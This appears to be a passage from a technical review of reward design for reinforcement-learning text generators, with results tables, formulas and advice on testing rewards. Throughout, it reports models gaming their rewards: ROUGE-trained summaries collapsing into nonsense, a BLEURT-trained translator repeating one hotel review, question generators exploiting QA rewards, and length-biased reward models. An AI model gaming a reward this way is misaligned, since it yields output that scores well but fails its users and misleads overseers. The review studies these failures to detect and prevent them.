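Böhm and colleagues then trained a reward model on the 2,500 ratings, which raised the rank correlation to 0.51. They used it to train a summarizer, which they compared with the same system trained on ROUGE. The ROUGE-trained version scored higher on ROUGE-L (38.5 to 37.5). But when three people rated summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3, the version with the learned reward averaged 2.20 and the other 1.75. Six of the 20 summaries from the ROUGE-trained version contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the other. The raters did not see a version without reinforcement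 learning, so the test shows that the learned reward was better than ROUGE, but not that training on ROUGE made the summaries worse.

### Rewarding summaries that answer questions

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019), in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, did include the model without reinforcement learning. Their reward tests whether a summary contains the facts in the article. A program takes sentences from the article and hides a name or other specific detail in each. A question-answering model then reads the summary and tries to fill the gaps. One score, F, measures how well its answers match the hidden words, and another, C, is the probability it gives to the correct answers. The researchers combined these scores with ROUGE-L and fitted the weights to human ratings of earlier summaries:

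$$R = 0.86 \, \text{ROUGE-L} + 2.27 \, C + 0.64 \, F$$

They also tried giving the three scores equal weights. Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 articles.

| Reward | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.44 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L alone | 41.60 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Three scores, equal weights | 38.33 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Three scores, fitted weights | 37.94 | 6.96 | 6.21 |
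| Human-written summary | | 7.27 | 7.40 |

The model trained on ROUGE alone had by far the highest ROUGE score and was almost unreadable, much like Paulus and colleagues' model without the text-prediction loss. Its summaries often began well and then turned into nonsense. The question-answering rewards made summaries more relevant, and with fitted weights they did so without a significant loss of readability. The paper gives the weight of text prediction (half) only for the models with question-answering rewards, so a different weight in the ROUGE model may explain part of the difference.

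Two models can also earn almost the same reward but differ noticeably in quality. The models trained on the two combined rewards have nearly identical average scores under the formula with fitted weights, at 136.43 and 136.40, but raters rated the one trained with equal weights a full point lower for readability.

The question-answering scores need no human-written summary, so the researchers could also train on articles without one. When they added the test articles to the training data, relevance rose to 6.80 and readability was 6.89. With a different set of articles from the same news sites, relevance was nearly as high (6.75) but readability fell to 6.40.

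### Comparing meanings instead of words

ROUGE gives no credit for a synonym. BERTScore addresses this with BERT, a language model from Google that turns each word into a vector that depends on its context. Each word in the output is matched with the most similar word in the reference, and the average similarity gives a kind of precision:

$$P = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{j} \max_i \cos(y_j, z_i)$$

Here y_j and z_i are the vectors for words in the output and the reference, respectively, and |y| is the number of words in the output. Matching each reference word to the output words gives recall, and BERTScore combines precision and recall into an F1 score.

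In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Semantic Rewards for Abstractive Summarization*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2019) used BERTScore as a reward for summarizing news. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, training with this reward raised BERTScore from 62.8 to 66.9 and ROUGE-L, which was not rewarded, from 29.5 to 31.0. Training on ROUGE-L instead raised ROUGE-L to 33.9 but lowered BERTScore to 60.1. A reward is more promising when training on it improves other measures too than when it lowers them.

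The human evaluation is less conclusive. Judges compared the BERTScore model's summaries with those of a model trained on ROUGE and text prediction. They found the BERTScore model's summaries more fluent in 54 percent of comparisons and less fluent in 32 percent, and more relevant in 49 percent and less relevant in 39 percent. They did not compare them with summaries from a model trained on text prediction alone. The researchers had also left out a rule that Paulus and colleagues used to stop their model from repeating phrases. Without it, 67 percent of the five-word sequences in the ROUGE model's summaries were repeats, compared with 22 percent for the BERTScore model. This difference may explain much of the BERTScore model's advantage in fluency.

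The learned translation metric BLEURT can fail much worse. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained translation models on one automatic metric at a time and measured how the others changed. When they trained an English–German model on BLEURT, its BLEURT score rose by 15 percent while its BLEU score fell to zero. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, the model wrote the same garbled German hotel review, which praises the location and the helpful staff. For another 386, it wrote the same review except for one capital letter.

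BLEURT gave the same hotel review a score of 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Pang and colleagues had found that a translation could score well on BLEURT despite repetition, but this review scored well regardless of the source text. The translation model's training data contained many hotel reviews, which probably made such sentences easy to find. Yan and colleagues suspect that BLEURT's training data also contributed.

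The failure depended on the language. Models trained on BLEURT to translate into English held steady on the other metrics and improved on several. For English–German, two changes each prevented the collapse. One gave the text-prediction loss 40 to 60 percent of the weight, and the other averaged BLEURT with BERTScore or with COMET, another learned metric. No people rated the translations, so these results show how to prevent a collapse but not whether the rewards made translations better.

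### PrefBERT and BLEUBERI

Experiments in 2025 applied reference-based rewards to stronger models. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions and writing tasks with long answers. Their reward, PrefBERT, is a small network that compares an answer with a reference. It is a learned reward model, trained on about 19,000 rated answers, but they also tested ROUGE-L, BERTScore and a larger reward model that does not use references.

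GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers did the same for 150 prompts, without seeing which model wrote each answer.

| Reward | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Answers people rated 4 or 5 | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 37.8% | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 41.7% | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 41.5% | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 51.0% | 258 |
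| Larger reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 31.7% | 710 |

Training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore did not clearly improve the answers. People rated the resulting answers very slightly higher than the original model's, while GPT-4 rated them lower. For a model half the size, GPT-4's average rating of the answers fell from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L as the reward and to 2.47 with BERTScore.

Of the four rewards, PrefBERT led to the best human ratings, but the printed figures contain an error. Its overall results, 3.36 and 51.0 percent, are lower than its results on each of the three datasets, which is impossible for an average. The true gain may therefore be larger. Some of the gain may come from formatting, because the raters often found structured answers easier to read. The PrefBERT model used structured formatting in 81 percent of its answers, compared with 29 percent for the original model.

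The larger reward model favored longer answers. GPT-4 rated the answers produced by training with it highest of the five, but people rated them lowest and complained that they were too long. A language model can share a bias with the reward, which makes it a poor substitute for human raters.

Unlike most studies, *BLEUBERI* includes a dummy reward. The researchers trained a copy of each of two Qwen models with a random number between 0 and 1 as the reward. The table shows average scores on four general instruction-following benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. "Imitation" means supervised fine-tuning on the reference answers.

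| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Learned reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The random reward barely changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains from BLEU don't come from training on just any reward. With Llama, imitating the references worked slightly better than using them to compute a BLEU reward.

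One reason for the good results is that BLEU agreed with people more often than its reputation suggests. The researchers tested BLEU on 889 pairs of chatbot answers that users had compared. With five references written by language models, it favored the user's choice 74.2 percent of the time, close to the 76.7 percent of the reward model they used in training. Always choosing the longer answer matched the user's choice 65.1 percent of the time, while BLEU with a single reference from a very weak model did so 60.9 percent of the time. But the pairs came from different chatbots. GRPO compares answers from the same policy, which may differ less in quality, so BLEU may be less accurate on those comparisons.

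The BLEU-trained model also did well on factual accuracy, which was not rewarded. An automatic check rated it above both the imitation model and the model trained with a learned reward on two sets of questions, and about level with the learned-reward model on a third.

For the human evaluation, two of the paper's authors compared 120 anonymous pairs of answers, one from the BLEU-trained model and one from the model trained with a learned reward. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5 percent of cases, and the other in 52.5 percent. They did not rate the starting model or the copy trained with the random reward, so the evidence that BLEU training improved the model comes from automatic judges.

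### Two studies of question generation

Studies of systems that write questions about a passage seem to conflict on whether designed rewards help. In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, Hosking and Riedel (2019) trained a model to write a question given a passage and the position of the answer in it. One reward measured fluency as the question's probability under a language model. Another measured how well a question-answering model could recover the intended answer. A further version added a discriminator that tried to tell generated questions from human ones and kept learning during training.

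Three crowdworkers rated 300 questions from 1 to 5.

| Training | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 3.34 | 3.12 |
| Fluency and answering rewards | 3.05 | 2.75 |
| Both rewards and the discriminator | 2.89 | 2.82 |
| Human-written questions | 4.67 | 4.72 |

Both rewards had improved on the automatic tests, but people found the questions worse. Training on a single reward led to cruder exploits. For a passage about the founders of the United Methodist Church, some of whom were Anglicans, the model trained only on the answering reward wrote "who in anglicans?" This points the question-answering model to the right place in the passage but isn't a sensible question. The model trained only on fluency repeated "according to the writings of the church's founders" in a loop.

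Xie, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions*, tested three rewards separately. Their fluency and answerability rewards were similar to Hosking and Riedel's, except that answerability was the question-answering model's confidence that it had found an answer. For relevance, they trained a classifier on human questions and damaged versions of them. Some of the damaged examples belonged to another passage, while others had a name replaced by one from the same passage or elsewhere. If P is the classifier's probability that a question is relevant, the reward is

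$$r_{\text{relevance}} = -\log(1 - P + \epsilon)$$

where ε is a small number that keeps the logarithm finite. Six workers rated questions about 200 passages without knowing which model had written them, with three ratings for each question.

| Reward | Fluency (1–5) | Relevance (1–3) | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 2.77 | 67% |
| Fluency | 4.07 | 2.78 | 61% |
| Relevance | 4.24 | 2.83 | 70% |
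| Answerability | 3.82 | 2.63 | 46% |
| All three | 4.10 | 2.72 | 53% |

The relevance reward improved all three ratings, while the answerability reward lowered all three, including the one it was supposed to raise. The share of questions that asked "what year" rose from 11.2 to 45.0 percent under the answerability reward. The question-answering model had probably learned to assign high confidence to such questions whether or not the passage contained an answer, because many questions in its training data asked about dates.

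The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, because a reward from a question-answering model was associated with lower ratings in both. None of the models that people rated in the first study used a reward close to the one that worked in the second. Hosking and Riedel's discriminator comes nearest, but people rated it only in combination with the two other rewards, and the researchers concluded that it had not learned a useful distinction. Xie and colleagues' classifier started from BERT and learned from deliberately damaged questions. Some of these had the same fault as the generator's own questions, such as names that do not appear in the passage, so the classifier could penalize mistakes the generator was making.

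Xie and colleagues attribute their results to how well each reward agreed with human ratings, and suggest checking this agreement before training. The check is useful but doesn't guarantee that training will improve the text. Hosking and Riedel found correlations of 0.44 between the answering reward and human ratings of relevance, and 0.36 between the language-model score and fluency. Both correlations are higher than those for Scialom and colleagues' question-answering scores, which did improve summaries. In Hosking and Riedel's data, a low reward reliably indicated a bad question, but a high reward did not indicate a good one, so they suggested using the scores to filter out bad questions instead of training on them.

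Whether the policy writes summaries or questions may also matter. In Scialom and colleagues' system, the questions come from the article, and the policy can earn the reward only by writing a summary that helps answer them. A policy that writes the questions itself can choose easy ones.

In *Ask to Learn*, Scialom and Staiano (2019) tried to limit that freedom while encouraging questions that go beyond a given sentence. The reward was a question-answering model's confidence given the surrounding paragraph, minus its confidence given only the sentence. A question that produces equally high confidence with both texts therefore earns no reward. Three people rated 50 samples from 1 to 5. Relevance rose from 2.54 to 2.65 and soundness fell from 3.21 to 3.09, differences too small to show an overall benefit.

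### Gains from rewards without information

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether the reward caused even the gains in BLEU. When they replaced a real reward with a constant, so that every sampled translation earned the same reward, BLEU improved by a similar amount.

This is surprising because a constant reward c has no effect on average:

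$$c \sum_y \pi(y) \nabla \log \pi(y) = c \, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = c \, \nabla 1 = 0$$

Each training step uses only a few samples. Without a baseline, training makes whatever the policy samples more likely to be sampled again. This can concentrate probability on a few outputs, usually ones that were already common. Choshen and colleagues suggest that the gains may come from this concentration, and that reinforcement learning probably helps only when the model is already close to the correct translation.

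Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, offer a narrower explanation. They found that real rewards also gave only small gains when the model was trained further on the kind of text it had already been trained on, and a dummy reward can easily match a small gain.

Given this result, a rise in BLEU after training is not evidence that the policy learned what the reward measures. The translations may still have improved, since a model that chooses its most likely words more consistently may well translate better. The comparison used BLEU, so it has no direct bearing on human ratings.

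With GRPO, a constant reward would make every advantage zero, so researchers use random numbers instead. The best-known example is a 2025 study of mathematics by Shao and colleagues. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points. Rewards based on correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more. The effect of random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test, and Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

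Researchers disagree about the cause:

- GRPO's limit on changes in probability may amplify what the model already tends to do. Qwen often reasons in the style of computer code, which seems to help it.
- The model may have seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training makes the model retrieve stored answers.
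- The strength of the starting model may matter most. Some experiments found gains in other model families and calculated that the effect of GRPO's limit is too small to explain them.

The prompt can matter too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the scores of Qwen's mathematics models before training depend heavily on prompt format, which can make later gains look larger or smaller. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The instruction can apparently bring out an ability that random updates then reinforce.

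These results do not show that random rewards improve writing. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, and a model that has already learned the method may need only a little training to use it. *BLEUBERI* did not find this effect when it used a random reward on general instructions. But a developer who trains a strong model to write more warmly or coherently could see a gain unrelated to the reward, especially on a benchmark older than the model.

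### Testing a designed reward

These experiments suggest a way to test a new reward before training. A developer can sample several replies to each of a few hundred prompts, have people rate them, and check whether the reward separates the best replies from the mediocre ones. The replies should come from the policy itself, because the reward will have to compare that policy's replies during training. A weak result is a reason to change the reward, but a strong result applies only to the kinds of text the policy writes before training.

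The developer then trains one copy of the model with the real reward and another with random numbers as the reward, using the same prompts, settings and number of steps. If reference answers exist, the developer can train a third copy to imitate them, to see whether reinforcement learning is worth the extra work compared with imitation.

During training, the developer should track several measures that are not part of the reward and that differ from it in kind. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same network tend to agree, so they may miss the same errors. A sharp fall in one of these separate measures is a warning, but a rise is weaker evidence that the text has improved. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, BLEU-4 rose from 13.46 to 13.95 with the harmful answerability reward, probably because the original questions were far too long and training shortened them.

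Comparing word frequencies before and after training can reveal habits that don't show up in an average score. Useful counts include the first words of replies, common phrases, headings and length. After training with BLEU, 27 percent of the larger Qwen model's replies and 52 percent of the smaller one's began with "Certainly!", which was rare before training. The word appeared in fewer than 1 percent of the reference answers, so the researchers think GRPO amplified an existing tendency and the models were not gaming the reward. If the copy trained on random rewards has the same habit, the hand-designed reward is probably not the cause.

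Both models must generate text with the same settings. In one of Scialom and Staiano's datasets, about 80 percent of the generated questions began with "are", mostly because of the stock question "Are there any other interesting aspects about this article?" The search method used to generate text favored this question, which appeared even without reinforcement learning.

Yan and colleagues used entropy to detect whole sentences that recur. If p_s is the share of outputs identical to sentence s, the entropy is

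$$H = -\sum_s p_s \log_2 p_s$$

H is 11.55 when all 3,003 outputs are different, as they were for the human translations. For the model that wrote hotel reviews, H was 6.58, the same as if the model had used only about 96 sentences equally often. Adding BERTScore to the reward brought H back to 11.55. H counts two outputs as different even if they differ by only one letter, so it works best alongside counts of shared phrases.

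Counts cannot replace reading the outputs. Someone should regularly read a random sample, along with the outputs that earned the highest rewards, where exploits are most likely to appear. Each output should be read to the end, because Scialom and colleagues' ROUGE-trained summaries looked reasonable at first and then deteriorated.

Training should stop when the other measures or the samples get worse, even if the reward is still rising. Yan and colleagues kept the version of each model that scored highest on the metric used as its reward. For English–German, the version trained on BLEURT came from step 5,750, long after its translations had collapsed, while those trained on BERTScore and COMET came from steps 100 and 550. Early in the BLEURT run, COMET had also improved, although BLEU and BERTScore had already begun to fall. Saving the model frequently makes it possible to return to an earlier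 point like this. The measure used to choose the stopping point will overstate the chosen model's quality, so the final test needs a different measure.

That final test should be a blind comparison by people outside the project, and it should include the starting model and the random-reward copy. Obvious clues to a model's identity should be removed, as *BLEUBERI*'s researchers did with openers such as "Certainly!" The number of comparisons matters as well. If two models are equally good, the standard error of the win rate over n independent comparisons is

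$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

or 5 percentage points for 100 comparisons and 2.5 for 400. A win rate of 55 percent could easily be chance in the first case and is fairly good evidence in the second. Several ratings of the same pair are not independent, so a small set of prompts remains weak evidence however many people judge it.
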